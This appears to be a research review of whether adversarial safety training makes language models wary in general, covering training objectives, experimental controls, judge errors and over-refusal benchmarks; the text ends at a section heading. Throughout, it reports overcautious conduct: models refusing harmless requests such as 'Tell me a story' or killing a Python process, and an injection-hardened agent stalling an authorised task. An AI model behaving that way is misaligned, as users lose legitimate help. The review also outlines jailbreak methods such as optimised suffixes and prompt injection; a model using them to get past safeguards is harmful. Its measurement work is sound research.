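# Whether adversarial safety training makes language models wary in general, and how to measure it

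## What adversarial safety training is and what general wariness would mean

Adversarial safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests even when they are worded to get past its defences. Developers look for inputs that make the model misbehave, then train it to refuse them. Attacks on the trained models succeed less often, but some of these models also start refusing harmless requests. The training may have changed only how they respond to prompts that resemble attacks, or it may have made them more cautious and distrustful in general.

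### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting model will continue any text, whether helpful or vile. Supervised fine-tuning, the first step towards turning it into an assistant, trains the model on example conversations, which raises the probability it gives to the answers in them.

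The next stage is preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic used it. Crowdworkers talked to a model, saw two candidate replies at every turn and picked the more harmful one. A second model, the preference model, learned from those choices to give harmful replies low scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the assistant to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has much the same effect without a separate scoring model. Given a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, it raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

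Refusal training applies these tools to harmful requests. For example, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024) paired each harmful request with a harmful completion and a refusal, and trained Meta's Llama 2 chat model towards the refusals and away from the harmful completions. This usually produces what Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (*HarmBench*, 2024) call a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Safety tuning is the general term for all such training after pretraining, whatever the technique.

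Ganguli and colleagues noted early on that "a model can simply be harmless by refusing to be helpful", so they trained their preference model to score both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Training against an attacker

Refusal training on a fixed list of requests leaves gaps. In early work, people searched for these gaps by hand, a practice known as red teaming. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 attacks written by 324 crowdworkers. The same year, Ethan Perez and colleagues automated the search by having one language model attack another. Adversarial training makes the search for attacks part of the training loop.

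Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, use a handy pair of example prompts, "Tell me how to make a bomb" and "Tell me how to make a cake". A refusal-trained model declines the bomb request. Then an attacker tacks a string of optimised gibberish onto the end of it, and the model starts explaining. Adversarial training finds that string, trains the model to refuse the bomb request with the string attached, and sends the attacker back to look for another. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, set a goal that amounts to

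$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{x'\in A(x_i)}\;P_{\theta}\big(y\text{ helps with }x_i \mid x'\big)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are harmful requests, and $A(x_i)$ is the set of disguised versions an attacker can build from $x_i$. A model with parameters $\theta$ replies to a disguised version $x'$ with $y$, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that $y$ helps with the original request. The inner part finds the $x'$ most likely to get harmful help. The outer part changes $\theta$ to make such help as unlikely as possible even in this worst case.

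A yes-or-no verdict provides no gradient for training, so developers use a substitute objective. The update raises the probability of a stock refusal under attack (the "toward" term) and usually also lowers the probability of a known harmful answer (the "away" term). *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) always used "Sorry, I can't do that" as the stock refusal in its experiments.

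The inner search is the expensive part. Mazeika's group used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which tries out token swaps in a suffix, and Xhonneux and colleagues put its cost at 2,570 passes through the model for a single attack. Their own method perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens, and needs 20. Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack deeper still, into the activations that the model computes between input and output. If $f_\theta$ turns a prompt into activations and $g_\theta$ turns activations into a reply, the objective becomes

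$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}\big)$$

where $y$ is now the refusal, $\tilde{y}$ the harmful answer, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model gives an answer low probability. The attacker shifts the activations by $\delta$, within a size limit $\epsilon$, until the harmful answer looks likely. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives one recipe: 16 gradient steps to find each shift, applied at four depths in the network, over 500 training steps.

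Both formulas cover only harmful requests, so they leave out the cake request, and a model that replied "Sorry, I can't do that" to every prompt would get a perfect score on the first one. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, Mazeika's group found that they needed an extra term for useful answers, or the model could end up refusing everything. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, add a penalty for any change in the model's next-token probabilities on a set of everyday chats. How far caution spreads beyond harmful requests depends on how well this extra material covers what people actually ask, and on how the model generalises from it.

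### Four meanings of general wariness

General wariness is the hypothesis that safety tuning makes a model more cautious or distrustful, even on inputs unlike the harmful ones in the training data. It overlaps with over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes over-refusal as refusal behaviour that generalises beyond harmful prompts. But over-refusal alone does not establish general wariness, because the harmless request may closely resemble the attacks in the training data.

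"General wariness" can mean at least four things, and a model can show one without the others. It might refuse more near-miss prompts, which are harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. It might refuse more ordinary prompts, such as school arithmetic. It might keep answering but stop relying on what users or outside sources tell it. Or it might merely describe itself differently on a questionnaire.

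Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer requests disguised by attacks the way it already answered the undisguised versions. On XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts that tend to sound unsafe, the original model complied with 84% and the trained one with 31%. On prompts that use a word like "kill" in a harmless sense, refusals rose from 8% to 68%. In one case the model called terminating a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands anyway. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 78.9% to 78.2%. The adversarially trained model in *CHASE* (2026) is similarly uneven. It refuses more than 70% of harmless prompts that involve figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or games and stories, yet it answers more than 60% in the factual categories. Jailbreaks rely heavily on fiction and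 role-play, so this looks more like a rule of thumb learned from the attacks than a general rise in caution.

The steady MMLU score is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a model can pass a multiple-choice exam and still refuse ordinary prompts in conversation. Xhonneux and colleagues found this in Zephyr + R2D2, the model that Mazeika's group had trained against GCG suffixes. It refused "Tell me a story" and answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests, most of them as mundane as baking a chocolate cake. Zephyr-7B, a related model without the adversarial training, answered all 40. Yet Zephyr + R2D2 scored slightly higher than Zephyr-7B on MMLU in its usual format (61.7% against 60.3%). That format leaves out the chat template, the markers that put a model into conversation mode. With the template added, Zephyr + R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions and Zephyr-7B refused none.

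Grammar seems to have triggered the refusals. The harmful training requests were mostly blunt commands, and so were the 40 harmless ones. The model refused a blunt request for a story but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered "Could you please explain to me how to build a bomb?", so danger was not what separated the refused prompts from the accepted ones. Polite rewording of harmful requests worked only 12.5% of the time, however, and how this model handles alarming vocabulary is unknown without a separate near-miss test. Still, these results make it hard to call the model wary of harm.

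A model can also show distrust without refusing a task. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) studied agents trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads through a tool, such as a web page or an email. They gave an agent an authorised password change and told it to finish the job without further help. The undefended model fetched the verification code with its tools and completed the change. The defended model began the task but stopped to ask the user for the code, which it could have looked up itself. This is tool-result distrust, a failure to act on legitimate guidance that arrives through a tool. Dhouib and colleagues suspect that the model learned a shortcut, because the training constantly pushes it away from following directions in tool outputs and gives it few examples where following them is right.

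A model can also distrust a user without refusing the request. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) define an assistant's trust as its willingness to make itself vulnerable to another party's actions, which in practice means acting on a claim it cannot check. They built 2,000 conversations, each with two possible replies. Both replies do what the user asked, but only one relies on the user's claim. "Distrust, in our formulation, is not refusal," they write. They could increase or decrease this reliance in six models by adding learned vectors to the models' activations. They did not change the models' weights, so the experiment leaves open whether safety tuning ever shifts activations in the same way. They also caution that their result does not prove that trust has its own direction inside a model, separate from related concepts.

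Self-report scales, questionnaires whose items respondents rate as descriptions of themselves, may not show how a model behaves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave such scales to language models after prompting them to play an agreeable character. They also measured sycophancy by checking whether a model dropped its answer to a moral dilemma once a user disagreed. Self-rated agreeableness rose sharply (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but sycophancy barely changed (0.03, p = 0.67), although studies of people suggest that it should have risen. The study used prompting rather than training and tested agreeableness rather than wariness, but a safety-tuned model could similarly agree with every item about suspecting strangers while treating its users exactly as before.

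In psychological testing, reliability is how consistent a score stays when only irrelevant conditions change, such as the order of the answer options. Validity is how well evidence supports a particular interpretation of the score, for example that a model with a high distrust score discounts what people tell it.

"Wary" and "trusting" are shorthand for patterns in a model's outputs. Lasnier and colleagues use "trust" this way and make no claim about subjective experience. The shorthand can still mislead, because the behaviors it groups together may each have a different cause in a model. Most people would expect a suspicious colleague to double-check emails, question requests and admit to being suspicious, and they can easily expect the same combination from a model.

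### Why the difference matters

General wariness would make a model less useful, and more refusals do not reliably mean more safety. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 models (r = −0.032). One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Because the comparison is between different models, it cannot show what happens when training makes one model refuse more, but it does show that a high refusal rate is not a sign of a safe model.

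A model can also treat some users unfairly. Zephyr + R2D2 tells a story to users who say "could you please" but refuses those who phrase the same request as an order. A model that distrusts its users would instead fail those who tell the truth about something they cannot prove, such as a professional qualification or a step they have already completed.

The standard measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that obtain the harmful behaviour. This rate falls whenever a model does less. Dhouib and colleagues note that an agent that stops calling tools or quits early gives an attacker fewer openings, so it has a low rate even though it fails at its job. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company used to train GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, after using earlier versions on each production model since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol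 fails on 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can look safer by refusing more, but says its tests found no loss of normal capabilities and no sign that the gains came from refusing legitimate requests or misusing tools. Such tests would probably not detect a model that still does every task but has become slower to believe the person asking.

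## Setting up a before-and-after comparison

The most direct test for general wariness is to train several copies of one checkpoint (a saved set of a model's weights) in different ways and give them all the same prompts. Because the copies start out identical, any difference between them comes from the training.

Released models rarely allow a before-and-after comparison. Several stages of training separate a chat model from its base model, the raw product of pretraining. If the chat model refuses more or scores differently on a questionnaire, any of these stages could be the cause. Two companies' models also differ in size, pretraining data and much else. The training objective can matter a great deal too. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-9B base model in several ways on nearly the same data. The copy trained only to imitate example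 answers refused 36.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, while the copy that also learned to write out its reasoning first refused 0.8%. A gap that large between two companies' models could therefore exist without any adversarial training.

### Controls, doses and seeds

Any fine-tuning changes a model, so the design needs a control copy, trained for the same length of time and with the same settings on data without adversarial content. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on a few hundred reactions to everyday events, written from the viewpoint of someone with a belief such as being worthless or being worthy. They then used a multiple-choice questionnaire to measure how often each model picked replies that expressed the belief. In three models, training control copies on emotionally neutral replies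 to the same events raised the share of "worthy" choices by 13.9 to 24.4 points. Training on "worthy" reactions added a further 5.0 to 16.7 points. Without the control, the whole rise would have seemed to come from the belief.

For adversarial training, the control can be a copy of the model trained on ordinary conversations instead of attacks. It also helps to train another copy to refuse the same harmful requests when they are stated plainly, without an attack. If that copy becomes as cautious as the adversarially trained one, the attacks did not cause the added caution.

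Latent adversarial training (LAT) needs one more check, because pushing a model's activations around can do damage whatever the training text is about. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) applied LAT to personality statements instead of harmful requests, which they call latent personality alignment (LPA). They trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while the attacker pushed its activations towards agreement. They also tried shuffling the answers, or using traits that have little to do with safety, such as artistic interests. These versions could eventually reach a low attack success rate too, but only with a severe loss of accuracy on a general-knowledge exam.

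Testing a model at several points in training shows whether its caution grows as training continues. A jump at a single checkpoint could be noise. Dhouib and colleagues, for instance, found that a model's ordinary answers changed more with further training against prompt injection. Amounts of training are hard to compare across methods, though. LPA brought attack success close to zero within 30 steps and LAT needed 100 to reach about 5%, but a LAT step uses far more data than an LPA step.

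Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds, which set chance details such as the order of the examples. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports that scores varied about as much with the seed as with the choice of test items, so small differences between single runs could not be interpreted. Merzouk and colleagues used eight runs, and Wu and colleagues used three seeds for four of their ten models. Adding test prompts can't replace extra runs, because it only measures the same trained copy more precisely.

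### Matching models on robustness

More safety training tends to both lower attack success and raise refusals. If a model trained with one method has had more training than a model trained with another, the method itself may appear to cause the extra caution. A matched-robustness comparison avoids this by choosing checkpoints with the same attack success rate and then comparing how the models respond to harmless prompts.

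Merzouk and colleagues used such a comparison to test whether their result arose simply because LPA makes a model refuse everything more. If it did, they reasoned, refusals of harmless prompts should rise in proportion to the fall in attack success. At comparably low attack success, the LPA model refused 66% of near-miss prompts and the LAT model 99%, compared with 53% for the starting model. However, the two models are less closely matched than they appear, because attack success was measured on HarmBench, the benchmark built by Mazeika's group, and the LAT model had been trained on HarmBench requests while the LPA model had not. It would be better to match the models on attacks that are new to both.

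The attack success rate also has to be measured the same way for both models, with the same number of attempts, sampling settings and judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published result in which a new attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, but the new attack had 392 tries at each request and GCG had one. They also got a Llama 2 chat model to comply with 83% of a set of supposedly harmful requests by asking each one 50 times with very random sampling.

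### Test inputs and what each explanation predicts

General wariness is a claim about inputs unlike the training data, so the test inputs should range from close to distant:

- **Harmful requests** show whether the safety training worked. They need checking by hand, because the set of supposedly harmful requests that Chouldechova and colleagues used includes one for tips on adult dating apps.
- **Near-miss prompts** share words or themes with harmful requests.
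- **Ordinary prompts** share neither.
- **Unrelated tasks** are jobs where a refusal is not the main thing to look for, such as finishing an authorised task with tools or acting on a user's claim that the model cannot check.

Zephyr + R2D2 refused blunt but harmless commands, so a prompt's distance from the safety training data has to account for wording as well as topic. Testers can check whether wording has an effect by writing each ordinary prompt both as a command and as a polite question.

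Distance from the training text can also be measured. Wu and colleagues scored each questionnaire item by how much more the target reply resembled the training text than the other replies did. Replies shifted by 39 points on the third of items with the highest resemblance scores and by 15 points on the third with the lowest. The effect weakened with distance but did not disappear, so one model may have both learned cues and changed more broadly.

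A fall in attack success after adversarial training is consistent with at least four explanations, so results on harmful requests alone cannot distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Near-miss prompts | Ordinary prompts | Unrelated tasks | Control fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned cues | Refusals rise | Little change, unless the wording resembles an attack | Little change | Little change |
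| General refusal tendency | Refusals rise | Refusals rise | Refusals appear here too | Little change |
| Distrust without refusal | Refusals stay flat | Refusals stay flat | The model relies less on users or tools | Little change |
| Fine-tuning damage | Answers get worse or refusals shift | The same | Accuracy falls | Moves in the same way |

If adversarial safety training makes models wary in general, the results should match either the pattern for a general refusal tendency or the pattern for distrust without refusal. The hypothesis fails if the adversarially trained copies stay close to the controls on ordinary prompts and unrelated tasks at every dose and across seeds. Researchers should set a numerical threshold for "close" before they see the results.

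The control only catches damage that any fine-tuning would cause. Detecting damage specific to adversarial training requires a test of ability in which the model can't choose a cautious answer. Wu and colleagues ran such a test on models trained to believe that they were incapable. On questions that both could answer, these models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. Without that option, the two kinds of model got about the same number of questions right, so the training had made the models more reluctant to answer without removing what they knew.

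### A worked example

Suppose researchers give 1,000 ordinary prompts to three copies of a model. The starting model refuses 10, the control 15 and the adversarially trained copy 40. The adversarially trained copy's refusal rate is 3.0 percentage points above the starting model's, but the control's rate also rose by 0.5 points. The excess over the control is 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5 points.

A different set of 1,000 prompts would have given slightly different counts. A refusal rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts has a variance of about $p(1-p)/n$, and the variances of two independent samples add up. The standard error of the difference is therefore

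$$\sqrt{\frac{0.040\times0.960}{1000}+\frac{0.015\times0.985}{1000}}\approx 0.0073$$

or 0.73 points. The approximate 95% interval is 2.5 ± 1.96 × 0.73, which runs from 1.1 to 3.9 points. It excludes zero, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole excess.

The samples are not really independent, though, because both copies answered the same prompts, and a prompt that trips one copy is more likely to trip the other. The variance of the difference between scores $A$ and $B$ is

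$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

and the calculation above left out the last term. A paired analysis includes it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general, because it gives a more powerful test for free.

Suppose that the adversarially trained copy also refused 12 of the 15 prompts that the control refused. Then 28 prompts drew a refusal only from the adversarially trained copy and 3 only from the control, and the interval narrows to 1.4 to 3.6 points. McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models, sets aside every prompt on which the copies agree. Fair coin tosses would split the other 31 at least as unevenly as 28 to 3 about five times in a million. Pairing also gives the researchers 28 specific prompts to read. If nearly all of them are blunt commands, learned cues are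 the better explanation.

Two other sources of error could still make the interval too narrow. If the prompts come in groups, such as 100 questions in ten wordings each, they carry less information than 1,000 separate questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for such groups can more than triple the standard error. The interval also ignores differences between training runs. If a second control run refused 30 prompts, the excess over that run would be only 1.0 point, and the simple interval would include zero.

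### Errors in judging refusals

All of these counts depend on deciding which replies are refusals. The usual options are a keyword search, a classifier trained to detect refusals, or a general-purpose language model prompted to judge the replies.

Keyword searches are quick and repeatable, but they make obvious mistakes. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that opens with "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort" and goes on to give advice. A search for "sorry" counts it as a refusal. The keyword list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) even includes "I don't", although people reviewed the replies afterwards. The study did not rely on a model alone because an over-cautious model might refuse to judge the replies.

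*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) checked both kinds of judge against three human annotators on 450 replies to XSTest prompts. Where the annotators agreed, a trained classifier called WildGuard matched them 96.3% of the time and keyword matching did so 90.0% of the time. The annotators disagreed on about 11% of the replies. These included requests for clarification and partial answers, such as a reply about bed bugs that declined to give specific pest control advice and then offered general information. A wary model might well produce more replies like these, so a yes-or-no label could hide the change researchers are looking for. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a third label, "ambiguous", for replies that only ask for missing information, but still counts an evasive reply with no real content as a refusal.

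The wrong judge can reverse a result. When Nguyen and colleagues used keyword matching to count refusals of safe prompts, the rate rose from 0.4% in the Gemma base model to 36.0% in the copy trained by imitation. With Llama Guard 3, a classifier that detects harmful content, the rate fell from 3.2% to 0.0%. They explain that a refusal is safe content, so Llama Guard does not flag it. Keyword matching can also miss a base model's refusals, because base models do not reliably use stock refusal phrases, which is another reason not to use a base model as the "before".

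A suitable judge can still create a false shift if it makes more mistakes on one copy than on the other. A judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of real refusals that it catches, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of real answers that it correctly passes. If the true refusal rate is $\theta$, then, following Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the judge will on average report

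$$q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

On ordinary prompts almost every reply is a real answer, so the second term can easily be much larger than the first. In the invented example, suppose that both copies really refused 15 prompts, but the adversarially trained copy had started apologising before it answered. If the judge misclassified 2.5% of that copy's 985 answers as refusals, and none of the control's, it would report 40 refusals against 15. All 25 extra refusals would be false, even though the judge classified more than 97% of the replies correctly.

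A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still distort the comparison between them. In an example constructed by Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of a distorted comparison, on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A standard correction that assumed the same error rates for both models widened that false deficit to 33.0 points. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model.

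When refusals are this rare, people can do much of the checking by hand. In the invented example, the judge flagged only 55 replies from the control and the adversarially trained copy. People can read all 55 without knowing which copy wrote each reply. They can read a random sample of unflagged replies from each copy in the same way, to look for refusals the judge missed.

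## Counting refusals of harmless requests

A refusal rate depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Chat models answer almost all everyday requests, so a random sample of them contains very few refusals. Most tests of over-refusal therefore use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which models refuse far more often. These refusal rates are useful for comparing two copies of a model, but they greatly overstate how often either copy would refuse requests in ordinary use.

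### Where the prompts come from

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Each is a short English question worded like a dangerous one. Some contain a word with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, or a fictional character's private details. The set also has 200 unsafe prompts, which differ from the safe ones as little as possible ("kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process"). Without the unsafe prompts, a model that agreed to everything would get a perfect score.

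With Meta's original system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation, Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and partly refused another 21.6%. Without it, the same weights gave 14% and 15.6%, so anyone comparing a model before and after training has to keep the system prompt the same. Mistral 7B almost never refused a safe prompt, but it also fully complied with 64% of the unsafe ones.

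XSTest soon became too easy, with Llama 3 70B able to answer nearly all of the safe prompts, as Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench*. They built a much larger set using Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions. The model wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as privacy, violence and self-harm, then rewrote each request as five prompts meant to be harmless but still likely to draw a refusal. For instance, a question about breaking into a house became a plea from someone who had lost their keys.

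Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. If they voted that it wasn't, a Mistral model answered it, and Cui and colleagues kept the prompt if the three models judged the answer safe. About 80,000 prompts remained. Cui and colleagues then made a smaller set, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, from prompts that at least three large models had refused.

Choosing prompts this way could have filled the hard set with harmful prompts mislabelled as safe, because models tend to refuse harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote are really harmful. At that upper limit, a set of 80,000 would contain more than 1,400 harmful prompts, enough to fill the hard set of 1,319. But two experts checked the whole hard set, and at least one of them objected to only 38 prompts (2.9%). On a second look, most of the 38 seemed difficult but safe, and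 about nine were debatable, such as a question about legal ways to bypass customs procedures. Labelling errors can therefore explain a few percentage points of a refusal rate on this set, but not a rate of 50% or 99%.

### What counts as a refusal

The two benchmarks sort replies differently.

| Reply | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to answer, even badly | Full compliance | Direct answer |
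| Declines and stops there | Full refusal | Direct refusal |
| Offers an alternative instead of an answer | Full refusal | Indirect refusal |
| Declines, then answers anyway | Partial refusal | No separate class |

OR-Bench includes both direct and indirect refusals in its headline rate. An offer to help decorate a piñata instead of smashing it counts as a refusal in either scheme. Replies in the last row are harder to classify because they decline and then answer. When asked about killing time at an airport, Llama 2 declined to suggest anything harmful or illegal and then listed ways to pass the time. With its original system prompt, it replied similarly to 68% of the prompts that used figurative language and refused 12% outright. Its overall refusal rate on XSTest is 38% if such replies count as answers and 59.6% if they count as refusals.

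Automated judges may also miss partial refusals. GPT-4 found them in 5.6% of the same replies, while the human annotators found them in 21.6%. A before-and-after study should therefore report partial refusals separately.

### Why a hard set gives high rates

The way Cui and colleagues chose the hard set guarantees high refusal rates for the models that did the choosing. Suppose that $m$ models each answer $N$ prompts, that model $j$ refuses a share $r_j$ of them, and that $c_i$ models refuse prompt $i$. If every prompt in the set has at least $k$ refusals, then

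$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j=\frac{1}{mN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\;\ge\;\frac{k}{m}$$

Cui and colleagues list six models they used for this purpose. With $k=3$ and $m=6$, the six must refuse at least half of the hard prompts on average, even if each refuses almost nothing in the full set. Their actual average is 62%. The table below gives the rates for five of them and for two models not on the list.

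| Model | Full set (80,000) | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 5.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 0.9% | 12.7% |
| Claude 2.1 (not on the list) | 52.9% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large (not on the list) | 1.4% | 9.7% |

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the hard set inflates refusal rates and recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use. But the full set also consists of prompts written to provoke refusals, so Claude 3 Opus would have refused far fewer than 9% of ordinary requests.

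The formula does not apply to a model that wasn't used to choose the hard set. That model's refusal rate depends on how closely its sensitivities match those of the models that were used, which is why Mistral Large and Claude 2.1 can be 90 points apart. A model's rate on the full set also can't be calculated from its rate on the hard set. Llama 2 70B and Claude 2.1 have almost the same rate on the hard set, but Claude 2.1 refuses nearly four times as much of the full set.

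### Paraphrases and longer conversations

Both benchmarks score each prompt separately, so they do not show whether a model would have answered the same question if it were worded differently. This matters because a model with a general tendency to refuse should turn down most versions of a question, while a model that has learned to refuse in response to particular cues should turn down only some.

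Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built the ParaGuard prompt set to look for such splits. They sampled 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar benchmarks and generated five paraphrases of each. Automatic filters removed versions that changed the meaning too much, barely changed the wording, or fell outside a set range of risk scores, leaving about 10,000 prompts.

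For every prompt $r$ that a model refuses, their method finds the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. It scores each accepted prompt $a$ against $r$ as

$$\mathrm{CS}(a,r)=0.4\,D+0.1\,P+0.5\,U$$

Here $D$ is the average distance between the two prompts' token embeddings, and $P$ is the average difference in the probabilities the model assigns to their tokens. $U$ is the difference in how unlikely each whole prompt is under the model, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refused prompt's confusion index is the average of the five scores. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose index is at least 0.75.

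Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B refused nearly the same share of ParaGuard, 4.65% and 4.66%, but their confusion rates were 40.88% and 0.40%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often while one has a much less stable boundary between what it answers and what it refuses.

The conclusion is plausible, but the hundredfold gap exaggerates the evidence for it. The average confusion index was 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, with a standard deviation of less than 0.04 within each model. The cut-off of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average and more than two standard deviations above Qwen's, so a modest difference in the averages becomes a very large difference in the rates. The index also may not measure contradiction. All three of its parts increase as the two prompts become more different to the model, whereas the most obvious contradiction would be to refuse one of two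 nearly identical prompts.

A breakdown of Mistral's refusals has a similar weakness, because it relies on small counts. The confusion rate was 59.4% (19 of 32 refusals) for low-risk prompts that closely resembled the original and 27.8% (5 of 18) for risky-looking prompts with different wording. With so few refusals, this is only weak evidence that the model is least consistent on the least risky prompts. For a before-and-after study, it would be simpler to count the groups of paraphrases in which a model answers some versions and refuses others.

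ParaGuard also shows how much test conditions matter. Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of ParaGuard's prompts but only 14.9% of the full OR-Bench set. The prompts were different, and Anonto and colleagues also put a safety instruction around every prompt, while Cui and colleagues used no system prompt.

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested whether models take account of the surrounding conversation. They first used 340 safe prompts in the style of XSTest. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of these, and Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%. They then wrote 30 scenarios, such as an ethics class or a magical world, with 20 prompts for each. The prompts are acceptable within the scenario, but many would be unsafe outside it.

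Models did much worse on the scenarios. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models tested, fully complied with 70% of the prompts over the first five turns and 56% over all twenty, which implies about 51% over the last fifteen. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model's replies gradually drift from the scenario and that later replies build on the drift.

A simpler reason may be that the model received the description of the scenario only on the first turn. After that, it saw only the new prompt and up to four of its own previous replies. By turn 20, its input no longer stated directly that it was in a magical world, so refusing to explain how to assassinate someone might have been sensible. The test shows that a model can lose track of why a request is harmless, but the later refusals are poor evidence of excessive caution. A better test would include the description on every turn and give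 the same conversations to a model before and after adversarial training.

### Near-miss prompts after adversarial training

In the matched comparison by Merzouk and colleagues, LAT raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 53% to 99% on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

The selection of the hard set can't explain the rise in refusals, because the starting and trained models answered the same prompts. Merzouk and colleagues rightly compare the trained models with the starting model's 53% refusal rate instead of with zero. Qwen3-8B is newer than OR-Bench and wasn't used to choose the prompts, so its high starting rate means it is sensitive to many of the same things as the older models.

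A lack of harmless training data does not obviously explain the refusals either. The LAT procedure used 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 harmless ones, which were included to keep the model useful. Merzouk and colleagues also stopped training when scores on general tests began to fall. The resulting model kept its measured abilities but still refused almost everything in the hard set. However, the paper does not report how many of the harmless prompts looked dangerous. If very few did, the model had little chance to learn that such prompts can be safe.

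A rise of 46 points can also come from a small change in the model. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that looks more dangerous than 5 on a ten-point scale. The hard prompts all score between 4 and 6, and school arithmetic scores below 1. If training lowers the cut-off from 5 to 4, refusals of the hard prompts rise from about half to all of them, and the model still answers every arithmetic question. Borderline prompts are therefore very sensitive to a small shift but a poor measure of how far it extends.

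The 99% refusal rate could reflect either a set of learned cues or a general tendency to refuse. Merzouk and colleagues did not count refusals of ordinary requests, and they had no copy of the model trained for the same time without attacks. They also counted direct and indirect refusals together, so the LAT model may have offered an alternative in many of its replies. The result is strong evidence that this adversarially trained model became more cautious about near-miss prompts, but not that it became more cautious about anything else.

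### Ordinary prompts after adversarial training

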